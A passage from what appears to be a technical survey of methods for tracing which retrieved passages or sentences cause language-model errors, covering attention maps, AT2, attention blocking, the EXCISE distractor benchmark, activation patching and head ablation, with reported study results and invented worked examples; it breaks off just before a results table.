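Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments on short answers in five languages. It matched the annotators' judgments in 83.4% of cases without calibration and 86.7% with it. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another reached 84.2% with machine translation. For longer answers, the researchers used that model to judge the citations. MIRAGE scored an F1 of 45.6 for Zephyr 7B, against 30.6 when Zephyr wrote its own citations. For Llama 2 7B the scores were much closer, at 27.6 and 26.0.

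Both tests measure whether a cited document supports the answer, and neither removes the document to see whether the answer depended on it. In one example from Qi and colleagues, a model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. According to the third retrieved document, entering the code would *stop* a siren that had gone off by accident. MIRAGE cited nothing for the sentence, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. But the model may have written the sentence because it misread the document, in which case the document caused the error and MIRAGE missed it. Deleting the document and rescoring the sentence would have helped to test this.

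### Attribution graphs of right and wrong answers

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced influence through the whole model instead of scoring the input. They replaced parts of each layer with sparse approximations that are easier to analyse, and held the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. Fixing the weights makes the computation linear, so they could split the answer's logit into contributions passed from token to token. These contributions form the edges of an attribution graph whose nodes are tokens.

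The study built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers by Llama-3-8B on each of three datasets of questions that take several passages to answer. The graphs of right answers had longer paths and more connections. In the graphs of wrong answers, more of the influence ran through a few central tokens. A classifier trained on the graphs detected wrong answers about 11.5% more accurately, on average, than asking the model whether its own answer was right.

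In a second set of 667 questions, Guo and colleagues mixed supporting passages with irrelevant ones. When the model answered wrongly, the question had more direct influence on the parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text, and the question's tokens had less influence on one another. The researchers conclude that the model had relied on text that resembled the question without working out what the question meant.

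These comparisons between right and wrong answers have the same weakness as comparisons of attention maps, since harder questions could produce both the sparse graphs and the errors. Freezing the attention weights adds a problem specific to distractors, because the graph then cannot represent any harm P2 does by drawing attention away from P1.

Guo and colleagues rescaled attention weights while the model was answering, rather than intervening on the passages or parts of the graph. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved text by 0.5. In the higher layers, they strengthened attention between the question and the model's own output. Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is evidence that the balance of attention affects accuracy. But they made all three changes together,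 so the result doesn't show which one helped, and they didn't test whether any particular passage caused any particular error.

### Two yardsticks

The ContextCite study did test cheap scores against removal, and it used two measures that later work has adopted. The first is the top-*k* log-probability drop. Remove the *k* sources with the highest scores and record how far the log-probability of the original response falls:

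```
top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the k top-scoring sources)
```

A larger drop means that the method found sources that mattered more. The second is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To compute it, researchers remove random sets of sources and, for each set, use the sum of the method's scores for the remaining sources as its prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the response. It is 1 if the method ranks the sets correctly and around 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the actual one.

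The Eiffel Tower map shows how the two can diverge. In case A, P2 has the most attention, and removing it lowers the log-probability of 1958 by 2.87, more than removing either of the others. The map therefore has the best possible top-1 drop. To keep the sums short, the LDS calculation here uses only the full prompt and the three single removals:

| Passages kept | Attention, summed | Actual margin |
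|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3 | 0.60 | +0.8 |
| P1, P2 | 0.55 | +0.9 |
| P2, P3 | 0.45 | +2.6 |
| P1, P3 | 0.20 | −3.2 |

The rank correlation is only 0.2. Attention weights are never negative, so the map predicts that removing P1 will make 1958 less likely, but removing P1 makes 1958 much more likely.

### Averaged attention

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with other methods, including averaged attention. They averaged each token's weight over all heads and layers and summed the results over each sentence. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries, and scored every sentence of every response separately.

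Averaged attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B, but badly with the smaller Phi-3-mini on the same datasets and measures. The paper concludes that attention is not consistently reliable for estimating a passage's effect.

This result is more awkward than a uniform failure, because an investigator who validated attention maps on one model could then use them on another without any warning that they fail there.

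Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found the same split in newer versions of both models. Averaged attention again did poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game, and averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. One head in layer 19 put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the three field goals, but two other heads that they plotted attended to unrelated parts of the report.

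### One coefficient per head

Their method, AT2, keeps the heads apart and learns how far to trust each one:

```
score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · A_h(s)
```

A_h(s) is head *h*'s attention to source *s*, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens. Each head has one coefficient, θ_h, which can be negative, for a total of 1,024 coefficients in Llama-3.1-8B.

AT2 learns its coefficients by masking a random half of the text 32 times in each of 2,000 training examples and recording how the probability of the response changes. It then adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict those changes as well as possible. Training starts from equal coefficients, which give averaged attention, so any improvement over averaged attention comes from what the masking reveals about the heads.

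AT2 needs the 64,000 runs only once for each model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every answer, so AT2 takes less computation overall once someone has analysed about 2,000 answers with the same model, and it isn't worth training for a single error.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of several datasets, using the top-5 drop and the LDS. The comparison came out as follows:

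| Method | Model runs per answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | None extra | Poor for Phi-3.5-mini, worse than AT2 throughout |
| Gradient norm | One backward pass | Worse than AT2 throughout |
| AT2 | Less than one, after training | About equal to ContextCite's approach with many removals |
| ContextCite's approach | 32 to 256 | The standard that AT2 aims for |

AT2 did about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on the task itself, and it transferred from single tokens to whole sentences. It also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, so that model's attention weights did contain the information, but averaging them had hidden it. Averaging may have hidden it because the large learned coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini cluster in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B they are spread more evenly, so a plain average may lose less information.

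This is the best evidence that attention weights can indicate what a passage does. It is also evidence that they have to be calibrated against the effects of removing passages, since the weights alone don't show which heads are trustworthy.

Even after calibration, AT2 leaves out interactions between tokens in the prompt, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It uses the attention weights at the positions where the response is written, so it can miss a distractor whose content arrives through the question's tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" will probably attend to the evidence for both, whichever word it writes. A model choosing between 1889 and 1958 would presumably attend to both P1 and P2.

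They also used AT2 to prune prompts, keeping only the top-scoring passages and asking the model to answer again. This improved answers on average on HotpotQA, where most of the passages are distractors. It would not help with case A, because P2 did the most to produce the wrong answer, 1958, and P1, which has the right date, worked against it. An accurate score would therefore keep P2 and discard P1. Repairing an error like this requires removing the most influential passages instead of keeping them.

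### When the higher score goes to the less important passage

Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval from Within*, ran a much larger set of single removals. Unlike Llama or Qwen, their model is an encoder-decoder, in which one half encodes each chunk of text separately and the other half reads the encoded chunks while writing the answer. One chunk's content therefore cannot leak into another's tokens before the decoder reads them, which makes this setting more favorable to attention-based estimates than an ordinary retrieval prompt.

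They compute the score by adding 64 trained tokens to the question and comparing the resulting attention queries with each chunk's encoded tokens. They use labelled examples to learn which chunks should score highly, so the score is not a raw attention map. They took 7,384 questions from HotpotQA, gave the model 20 chunks for each, and removed one chunk at a time, making 147,680 removals. For each removal, they measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats (natural-log units), and the fall in exact match, the share of answers that match the reference answer word for word.

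| Rank of the removed chunk | Fall in log-probability (nats) | Fall in exact match (points) | Share annotated as supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 7.2 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5.7 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.3 | 20% |
| 4–5 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 6–10 | 0.07 | −0.5 | 3% |
| 11–20 | 0.04 | −0.1 | 1% |

Removing a chunk lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by steadily less as the chunk's rank drops. A reduction of 1.43 nats makes the correct answer about a quarter as likely. The score also separated chunks whose removal caused a reduction of more than 0.5 nats from the rest with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a score based on similarity to the question.

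The score is less useful for comparing the chunks that matter. Each of these questions has two supporting chunks. When the model had both, the answer depended more on the higher-scoring chunk in only 47.3% of cases (95% interval 46.0% to 48.6%). Hoffer and colleagues call this no better than chance, though it is slightly worse.

Dividing the table's drops in log-probability by the share of supporting chunks gives about 2.0 nats at each of the first three ranks. The drop therefore seems to shrink at lower ranks because they contain fewer supporting chunks, not because the supporting chunks there matter less. Hoffer and colleagues argue that the share of supporting chunks does not fully explain the pattern, but in their figures for supporting chunks alone, the drop is larger at lower ranks. Removing a supporting chunk ranked first lowered the log-probability by 2.06 nats, and removing one ranked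 between 11 and 20 lowered it by 3.54.

One of the two supporting chunks contains the answer, and the other, the bridge, connects the question to it. Removing the chunk with the answer caused an average drop of 6.05 nats, compared with 0.16 for the bridge. Yet the bridge was more likely to be among the score's top five (78.3% against 66.1%), presumably because it shares more words with the question. The score is good at finding the two relevant chunks but poor at identifying which one the answer depends on.

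All of these figures concern the correct answer. If a distractor pushed the model towards a wrong answer, removing it would raise the correct answer's probability, and the averages could easily hide a few such cases.

### From an average to a single map

An investigator usually has one wrong answer and one map. With an AUC of 0.78, a chunk that doesn't matter outranks one that does 22% of the time, so if one chunk out of 20 is responsible, on average about four of the other 19 will score higher. In the Hoffer experiment, the investigator would also do no better than chance at choosing between two relevant chunks.

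The averages also combine right and wrong answers. A method can score well overall because it works on the many answers that follow clearly from one passage, yet fail on the confused answers that someone would want to diagnose. Neither ContextCite's evaluation nor AT2's was designed to test wrong answers separately.

A method can also do well on these measures when its scores are the wrong size. The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions within one prompt, and the correlation used to train AT2 would not change if every score were ten times larger. A method could therefore rank P2 first in both case A and case B and get a perfect result in each, even if its scores didn't show that P2 hardly matters in case B.

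For a long text, a calibrated score can still reduce the number of runs needed. Removing each sentence of a 98-sentence text in turn takes 98 runs beyond the original. Removing only the five top-scoring sentences, first one at a time and then all together in case some repeat each other, takes six. If the answer stays the same after the joint removal, the cause may be a sentence that the score ranked too low, or the model's own memory. Removing all the retrieved text takes one more run and helps to tell which.

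## Blocking or strengthening attention to the passage

Deleting P2 tests whether the error depends on it, but not how its content reached the answer. Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, leaves P2 in the prompt and stops chosen tokens from reading it. It works in four steps:

1. Choose the readers (the answer position, for example) and the layers and heads where the block will apply.
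2. Run the prompt. In each of those heads, just before the softmax, replace the score that each reader gives to each of P2's tokens with minus infinity.
3. Let the softmax run. It gives P2's tokens a weight of exactly zero, and the head's other weights grow until they add up to 1 again.
4. Finish the run and record the margin.

Transformers already use a mask of this kind to stop tokens from reading later ones, so blocking only adds entries to it.

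### Choosing the readers and the layers

In case A, where the wrong date depends on P2, different blocks might give these margins (invented, like the earlier ones):

| Readers that cannot read P2 | Layers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.8 |
| Answer position | All | +0.5 |
| Every later token | Middle third | −1.6 |
| Every later token | All | −3.2 |

Blocking attention to the passage from only the answer position stops direct reading but leaves the indirect route through P3 and the question open. Blocking it from every later token in the middle layers cuts both routes in those layers, but doesn't remove anything the lower layers have already copied.

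When the block covers every later token in every layer, no token after P2 can depend on it, and the tokens before P2 could never attend to it. Blocking should therefore give nearly the same result as deleting P2, except that P3 and the question keep their positions in the prompt. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, compared blocking with deletion on Llama-3.1-8B, using medical exam questions with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

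If the answer is longer than one token, each new token needs the same block, because it can also attend to the passage. Even if a narrow block changes little, the model may still use the blocked route. For example, P2's date may reach the answer position both directly and through the question, and either route may be enough on its own.

### What the softmax does with the freed weight

Step 3 has a side effect. Suppose a head at the answer position gives P2 a total weight of *a*. Let *P* be the part of the head's effect on the margin that comes from P2's tokens, and *U* the part that comes from everything else. Blocking removes *P* and multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − *a*):

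```
before = P + U
after  = U / (1 − a)
change = −P + (a / (1 − a)) · U
```

With *a* = 0.4, *P* = +0.5 and *U* = −0.6, the head's effect on the margin goes from −0.1 to −1.0. Removing P2's content accounts for −0.5 of the −0.9 change. The other −0.4 comes from amplifying the other sources, which were already pushing the model towards 1889.

Amplification can also hide an effect. In the earlier table of weights and values, a head gave P2 a weight of 0.40 and got +0.20 from it and +0.20 from the rest of the prompt. Blocking P2 in that head would remove the first 0.20 but amplify the rest of the prompt's contribution by 0.13. The head's total contribution would fall by only 0.07, so P2 would seem to matter a third as much as it does.

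Whether to count the amplification depends on the claim. Deleting a passage also makes the softmax redistribute its weight among the remaining tokens, so an estimate of dependence on the passage should include both terms. This covers the case where a distractor supplies no content (*P* = 0) but still causes the error by drawing attention away from P1. For the narrower claim that this head copied 1958 from P2, only −*P* is relevant. A researcher can isolate it by setting P2's weights to zero after the softmax and leaving the other weights unchanged.

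The factor *a*/(1 − *a*) is about 0.05 when the blocked text receives 5% of a head's attention, 0.67 at 40% and 9 at 90%. Blocking is therefore a mild change for most passages, but a drastic one for an attention sink such as the first token.

### Blocking a sentence that is known to mislead

Hong and colleagues wrote their irrelevant sentences to favour particular wrong options. Each sentence either attributes a medical detail to someone other than the patient or uses a medical term as a joke or metaphor. In one question, the right answer is smudge cells, but Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to teardrop cells after they added a sentence mentioning that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers.

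A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote eight candidate sentences for every wrong option. Hong and colleagues kept the one that most strongly steered that same model towards a wrong answer, so the benchmark is a stress test and gives little evidence of how often ordinary remarks mislead a model. Nine other models lost 19 to 32 points on it. Two doctoral students at a medical school checked 100 of the questions, and neither thought that any added sentence changed the correct answer.

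Hong and colleagues also wrote sentences that point to the *right* option. These serve as a control, because a model that ignores the sentence should do equally well whichever option it points to. They compared two interventions on four models. One was to block attention to the sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head. The other was to switch off a fixed set of heads that a search had linked to distraction, following earlier work on "contextual entrainment" heads, which favour tokens that have already appeared in the prompt. The average accuracies were:

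| | Sentence points to a wrong option | Sentence points to the right option |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Switching off selected heads | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Blocking attention to the sentence | 64.4% | 65.0% |

Without any added sentence, the four models averaged about 65%, and blocking returned them to that level whether the sentence had raised or lowered their accuracy. Switching off heads made the models avoid whatever option the sentence suggested, even when that option was correct (last column). It also lowered accuracy by about 7 points on questions with no added sentence. An experiment that tested only misleading sentences would have missed both effects, and switching off heads would have looked like a partial success (middle column).

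An average near 65% could still include questions that blocking failed to repair, so Hong and colleagues looked at the questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had answered correctly until the distractor was added. Blocking the distractor restored 90% to 94% of these answers. The models may have only slightly favored the correct answer on some of the others, so the shifted position of the later text could be enough to change it.

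### Finding the sentence without a label

Usually nobody has marked the distractor. The EXCISE method looks for it by blocking each sentence in turn and scoring it by how much the model's current decision weakens:

```
score(i) = m − m_i
```

Here *m* is the margin between the model's two leading options, and *m_i* is the margin between the same two options with sentence *i* blocked. This measures the removal effect by blocking, which takes one run per sentence and doesn't require knowing the right answer.

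When a question contains no distractor, the highest-scoring sentence is often the clinical finding that the right answer depends on, and blocking the top sentence in every such question lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points. EXCISE therefore blocks the top sentence only if it fits the rest of the case much less well than the other sentences do. To measure fit, it runs the model on each sentence alone and on the rest of the case alone, and compares the internal vectors from the two runs. When a distractor had changed the model's answer from right to wrong, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence 78% to 93% of the time.

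With the check in place, accuracy rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points on three models but fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points on questions without a distractor. To trace the remaining failures in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, Hong and colleagues examined cases where the distractor had flipped the answer. The score ranked the distractor first in 90% to 91% of these cases. The check let 81% to 95% of those through, and blocking then restored the right answer in 93% to 95% of the cases that passed. Overall, EXCISE recovered 71% to 81% of the flipped answers.

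An investigator who already knows the right answer doesn't need the check, because the margin between the wrong and the right answer shows whether a sentence helped or hurt. EXCISE's score shows only that the sentence supported the current decision.

Asking the model which sentence is irrelevant is a poor substitute for blocking attention to that sentence. In the parrot example, Llama-3.1-8B called the parrot a red herring in its written reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells. When Hong and colleagues blocked attention to the parrot sentence, the model chose smudge cells.

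### Letting attention choose the sentence

Hong and colleagues also let the answer position's averaged attention choose the sentence to block, and then applied the same check as before. In the original benchmark the distractor is nearly always the last sentence of the case, so they also tried it in the middle and at the start. These are the accuracies (in %), averaged over the two kinds of distractor:

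| Model | Position of the distractor | No intervention | Attention chooses | Blocking score chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | End | 34 | 34 | 56 |
| | Middle | 42 | 42 | 58 |
| | Start | 44 | 47 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | End | 41 | 54 | 57 |
| | Middle | 48 | 51 | 57 |
| | Start | 48 | 49 | 58 |
| Meerkat-8B (a medical version of Llama-3) | End | 38 | 57 | 59 |
| | Middle | 49 | 53 | 59 |
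| | Start | 49 | 50 | 59 |

When the distractor was at the end, attention did almost as well as the blocking score on the two Llama models but did not help on Qwen3-8B. When the distractor was at the start, attention gained only 1 to 3 points on any model, while the blocking score gained 10 to 15.

The success with distractors at the end is probably due more to their position than to their content. When the distractor used a medical term as a joke or metaphor, blocking the last sentence of every case, regardless of content, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 21.6 points, compared with 22.1 points for blocking the known distractor. If the answer position tends to attend to recent text, an attention map will highlight the distractor whenever it comes last.

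These accuracies show only indirectly how often attention selected the distractor, because a wrong choice may fail the check and leave the answer unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, the sentence selected by attention passed the check in only 15% to 20% of the questions with a distractor, compared with 48% to 49% for the sentence selected by the blocking score. This suggests that attention usually selected a sentence that fitted the case instead of the distractor.

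AT2, which learns a coefficient for each head, scored about 51% on Llama-3.1-8B wherever the distractor was. Its score varied less with position than that of plain averaging, but was 3 points lower when the distractor came last. ContextCite came within 1.6 points of the blocking score at every position, but needed 3.3 times as many runs.

A further experiment gives some support to attention weights as evidence of distraction. Hong and colleagues inserted one to three more irrelevant sentences, none written to favour any of the question's options, and the original distractor became weaker. The answer position's attention to the distractor fell by 22% to 32% with three extra sentences, and the distractor's median score under blocking fell by half or more. With one extra sentence, the wrong option tended to lose more of its lead over the right one on questions where attention to the distractor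 fell further.

But the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the model and the kind of distractor. Even at 0.37, one ranking accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. The extra sentences also changed the prompt's content and length, so the experiment doesn't show that losing attention weakened the distractor. A fall in attention is a weak sign that a sentence has lost influence, and would be a poor guide for a single question.

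### Routes from distracting images

Blocking can also trace how distracting images affect an answer. Besides the two blocks already described, on the answer position and on all text, Huynh and colleagues tested two others in Qwen2.5-VL. All four covered layers 9 to 17 of its 28 layers. With five distracting images in each prompt, they counted how many of 2,323 errors caused by the distractors each block corrected, and how many of 4,118 right answers it spoiled:

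| Block | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position cannot read the distractors | 3% | 2% |
| No text after the images can read the distractors | 47% | 5% |
| No token outside the distractors can read them | 56% | 5% |
| No image can read anything before it | 10% | 57% |

The second and third blocks mostly correct the same errors, since the wider block also corrected 92% of the errors that the text block corrected. Most of the damage that blocking can undo therefore passes through text tokens. None of the four blocks covers the question's tokens while leaving the answer position free, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the 47% depends on the question's tokens alone.

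Blocking attention to the text had the most effect in the middle layers. Blocking it in all 28 layers corrected 57% of the errors, only 10 points more than blocking it in layers 9 to 17 alone. Depending on the benchmark, blocking it in just the first nine layers corrected 8% to 33% of the errors, and blocking it in just the last ten corrected 5% to 13%.

Even the block in all 28 layers left 43% of the errors uncorrected. This may be partly because the relevant image's tokens could still attend to any distractors that came before them and pass that content to the text. Blocking also does not shorten the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the distractors with black images of the same size, accuracy across three models still fell by 3.2 points, compared with 13.3 for real distractors.

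The last block in the table did far more harm than good. It stops every image, including the relevant one, from reading any earlier text or images, including the first token of the prompt, which is a sink. If a head gives the sink 90% of an image token's attention, removing the sink multiplies the token's other weights by ten. This may explain the harm, though Huynh and colleagues did not test it. One of their results suggests that the block does harm because the model was not trained with it. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL with a similar mask in the later layers, its average accuracy with distractors was 67.0%, against 66.6% after the same training without the mask.

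They also found that identifying the relevant image is not enough. With five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL picked out the right image more than 81% of the time on every benchmark. But telling it which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points of accuracy it had lost. Removing the other images after a correct choice restored its accuracy in full.

To fix this, they trained the model to give the same answers with and without distractors. With five distractors, this raised accuracy from 51.4% to 67.0%, and the question's tokens attended less to the distractors and more to the relevant image. The same shift occurred in a model trained on the same examples without the consistency requirement, but that model reached only 64.1%. The change in attention may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

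Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, blocked a different link. Their models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the pictures contained added objects, such as a birdcage in a picture of a vehicle. Accuracy was close to zero when more than half of the visual details in the reasoning described the added objects, and above 97% when less than a fifth did.

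This pattern alone doesn't show whether the reasoning led to the answer or the model chose its answer first and wrote reasoning to match. Bae and colleagues blocked attention from the final answer's tokens to the words about the added objects, and accuracy rose. Blocking attention to the words about the real subject lowered it. They conclude that the reasoning probably drives the answer. Because they blocked attention only from the final answer's tokens, the experiment doesn't show how the added objects got into the reasoning.

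### Raising attention to the right text

A researcher can also strengthen attention, by adding a positive number β to chosen scores before the softmax. If a head gives a passage a share *a* of its attention, the new share is:

```
new share = a · e^β / (1 − a + a · e^β)
```

Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *QRAE*, did this with models that search for documents over many steps. Using 100 questions whose retrieved text contained the answer, they selected two to five heads per model that put a lot of attention on the answer's tokens. They then added β to those heads' scores for every token of the gold passage and counted how often the model completed the task. The middle column gives the effect of β on a head assumed to start with 1% of its attention on the passage.

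| β | Share after the boost, starting from 1% | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 7% | 11% |
| 4 | 36% | 15% |
| 6 | 80% | 19% |

The success rate rose steadily once the boost passed a certain size. Boosting only the marked evidence within the passage helped less, with a success rate of 15% to 16% at β = 6. Applying the boost only while the model read the prompt worked as well as keeping it on while the model wrote, so these heads seem to affect the answer before the model starts writing it.

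This is some evidence that attention to the gold passage in these heads affects the outcome. Tan and colleagues do not name the model or benchmark for this test, or give the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, a rise from 11% to 19% would be about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs were independent, which could be chance. With several hundred tasks, it would be convincing. They also report no run that boosts attention in randomly chosen heads or to an irrelevant passage, so part of the gain could come from a more general effect of disturbing the heads. Even at the strongest boost, 81% of tasks still failed, so in most tasks low attention to the gold passage in these heads can't have been the only problem.

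Dangal and Shakya had much less success with the same kind of boost. Their method, relay-aware attention, adds up to 2.0 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers. They had proposed that such words relay context along a sentence. A bias of 2.0 can increase attention sevenfold for a token that starts with a tiny share of it, but at the strongest setting attention to these words rose by only 16% to 24%, partly because hundreds of tokens got the same boost and competed with one another.

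GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did 2.8 points better at a distance of 15 tokens and 1.5 points worse at 40, and the effects cancelled out overall. Llama-3.2-3B did worse by up to 5 points, but in only two runs. Dangal and Shakya measured the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so the boost may not have raised attention at longer distances.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words matter through the information their vectors have accumulated, not through the attention they receive. Their result has little bearing on what would happen if the passage P1 received more attention, because the boosted words were not evidence for any particular answer.

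### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which tokens' attention the researchers blocked. In the studies by Huynh and colleagues and by Nguyen and Salim, changing only the answer tokens' attention had little effect because other tokens could still pass on the misleading content. Bae and colleagues also blocked only the answer tokens' attention, but they saw an effect because the misleading content was already part of the model's own reasoning, which the answer tokens attend to directly.

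The 47% and the rise from 11% to 19% also have different denominators, so they are not comparable. Huynh and colleagues counted only errors that had appeared when they added distractors, so removing the distractors would correct every one of them. Tan and colleagues counted all tasks, including any that no amount of attention to one passage could fix.

Blocking every later token from attending to the distractor in every layer removes all of its influence. Strengthening attention in a few heads leaves the distractor in place, and every other head can still attend to it. A failed attempt at strengthening is therefore weaker evidence against a role for attention than a failed block across all layers and later tokens would be.

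None of these blocking experiments used an ordinary retrieval prompt in which a gold passage competes with a plausible wrong one. Hong and colleagues come closest, but their distractors are single sentences that have little to do with the rest of the case. P2, by contrast, resembles P1 and gives a competing date. Blocking attention to P2 would still work, since a block doesn't depend on what the text is about. But EXCISE's check would probably accept P2 because it fits P1 and the question, and flag P3, the harmless passage, as out of place.

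## Patching and ablating components inside the model

Blocking attention to P2 can show which tokens passed its content on, but not what any particular head or layer did with that content. To study this, researchers change a component's output while the model runs. In activation patching, the new output comes from the same component in another run:

1. Clean run: run the prompt without P2, record the margin, and store the output of one component at one token.
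2. Distracted run: run the prompt with P2 and record the margin.
3. Patched run: run the prompt with P2 again, but overwrite that component's output with the stored one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Work out how much of the distractor's effect the patch removed:

```
recovery = (distracted margin − patched margin) / (distracted margin − clean margin)
```

In case A, the clean margin is −3.2 and the distracted margin is +0.8. Suppose patching one head at the answer position lowers the margin to −1.2. The recovery is (0.8 + 1.2) / (0.8 + 3.2), or 50%. Because the margin is negative, the model now answers 1889, even though half of P2's effect remains. The same formula works for accuracy, with the signs reversed.

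The component could be a head, an MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each token separately) or the whole residual stream at one token. The stored value needs a matching position in the other prompt. The last token and the question's tokens have counterparts in both runs, but P2's tokens have none in a prompt without P2. To patch at those positions, a researcher has to fill P2's place in the clean prompt with other text of the same length.

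### Patching in both directions

Patching a clean value into the distracted run tests whether restoring that component is enough to correct the error. Patching a distracted value into the clean run tests whether that component's changed output is enough to cause the error. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose heads A and B both bring 1958 to the answer position, and a researcher patches only head A:

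| | Clean value into the distracted run | Distracted value into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough for the error | Margin +0.7, 2.5% of the effect removed | Margin +0.7, 97.5% of the effect produced |
| The error needs both heads | Margin −3.1, 97.5% of the effect removed | Margin −3.1, 2.5% of the effect produced |

Head A's distracted output is sufficient but not necessary for the error in the first row, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. A researcher who only patched clean values into the distracted run would miss both heads in the first row.

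In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5% with the passage last, where the options can't attend to it. When they copied the options' internal states from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt, in the middle and later layers, accuracy rose by 6.0 points, only about 40% of the gap. When they blocked attention from the options to the passage in the passage-first prompt, accuracy fell by 26.8 points, so the models rely heavily on that attention when the passage comes first.

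Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, patched in the second direction. They studied ATLAS, an encoder-decoder model trained together with its retriever, and replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same kind, such as Tehran with Rome. Their outcome Y is the log of the probability of the new answer divided by that of the true one, so it works like the margin:

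```
total effect    = Y(altered passage) − Y(original passage)
indirect effect = Y(original passage, one component's value from the altered run) − Y(original passage)
```

The experiment used only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without the passage, so the model always had a correct memory available. When the answer in the passage was replaced, ATLAS still tended to copy the replacement. The largest indirect effects were at the tokens of the replaced answer, and MLPs in the middle layers had much larger effects than attention did, so an analysis of attention heads alone would have missed most of this. ATLAS has a separate encoder, though, so the result may not carry over to decoder-only models like Llama.

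### Switching a head off

Head ablation disables a head instead of giving it a value from a matched clean prompt. There are three common replacements for its output:

- Zero removes the head's output entirely.
- The mean is the head's average output over many prompts.
- A resampled value is the head's output on some other prompt, usually drawn at random several times.

The choice of replacement matters because a head may add roughly the same thing to every prompt. Suppose a head contributes +1.5 to the margin with P2 in the prompt, and +1.2 on average over many unrelated prompts. If we ignore how later layers respond, setting its output to zero lowers the margin by 1.5, which would suggest that the head accounts for over a third of P2's effect of 4.0. Replacing its output with the mean over the unrelated prompts lowers the margin by only 0.3, because the other 1.2 has nothing to do with P2.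 Resampling gives about the same answer on average, and uses only values that the model produces.

### Paths, gradients and direct contributions

Patching a head's output changes the input to every later component that reads it, while path patching changes the input to only one chosen component. If head A writes 1958 into the question's tokens and head B reads it from there, a researcher can give head B the clean version of A's output while every other component still receives the distracted version. If the margin falls, some of P2's effect passed from A to B.

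Testing every component this way takes many runs. Patching each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads separately at 300 tokens would take over 300,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass:

```
estimated change in margin = (clean output − distracted output) · gradient of the margin with respect to that output
```

Attribution patching is gradient times input applied inside the model, so it fails in the same cases. For example, if heads A and B can each cause the error on their own, the estimates for both will be close to zero. It is useful for choosing which components to actually patch.

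Direct logit attribution splits a logit into what each head added to it directly. It takes even less computation, but it changes nothing in the model, so it isn't an intervention and can't show what the logit would have been without a given head. A head in layer 5 that copies 1958 into the question's tokens contributes nothing directly at the answer position, although the whole error may depend on it. A head in layer 30 may make a large direct contribution that another head would supply if the first were removed.

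### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, used ablation to look for the attention heads behind distraction. They put a sentence or a single word before short factual prompts and recorded how the next-token probabilities changed in five models. Any token in the added text became more likely, even one picked at random, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made the model more likely to answer "Promotion". The tokens usually started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the added text could multiply these by 10 to 100. False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones.

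Niu and colleagues searched for the responsible heads in Llama-3.1-8B by giving each head an on/off switch and training only the switches. The training rewarded increasing the correct token's lead over the distracting one and penalised switching off more heads. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so they trained a smooth, randomised approximation of it. Because the search adjusts all the switches together, it can find heads that matter only in combination.

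They repeated the search for 15 relations, such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour, and found sets of 30 to 110 heads. For capitals the set had 36. These are the results on test questions about capitals that the search had not used:

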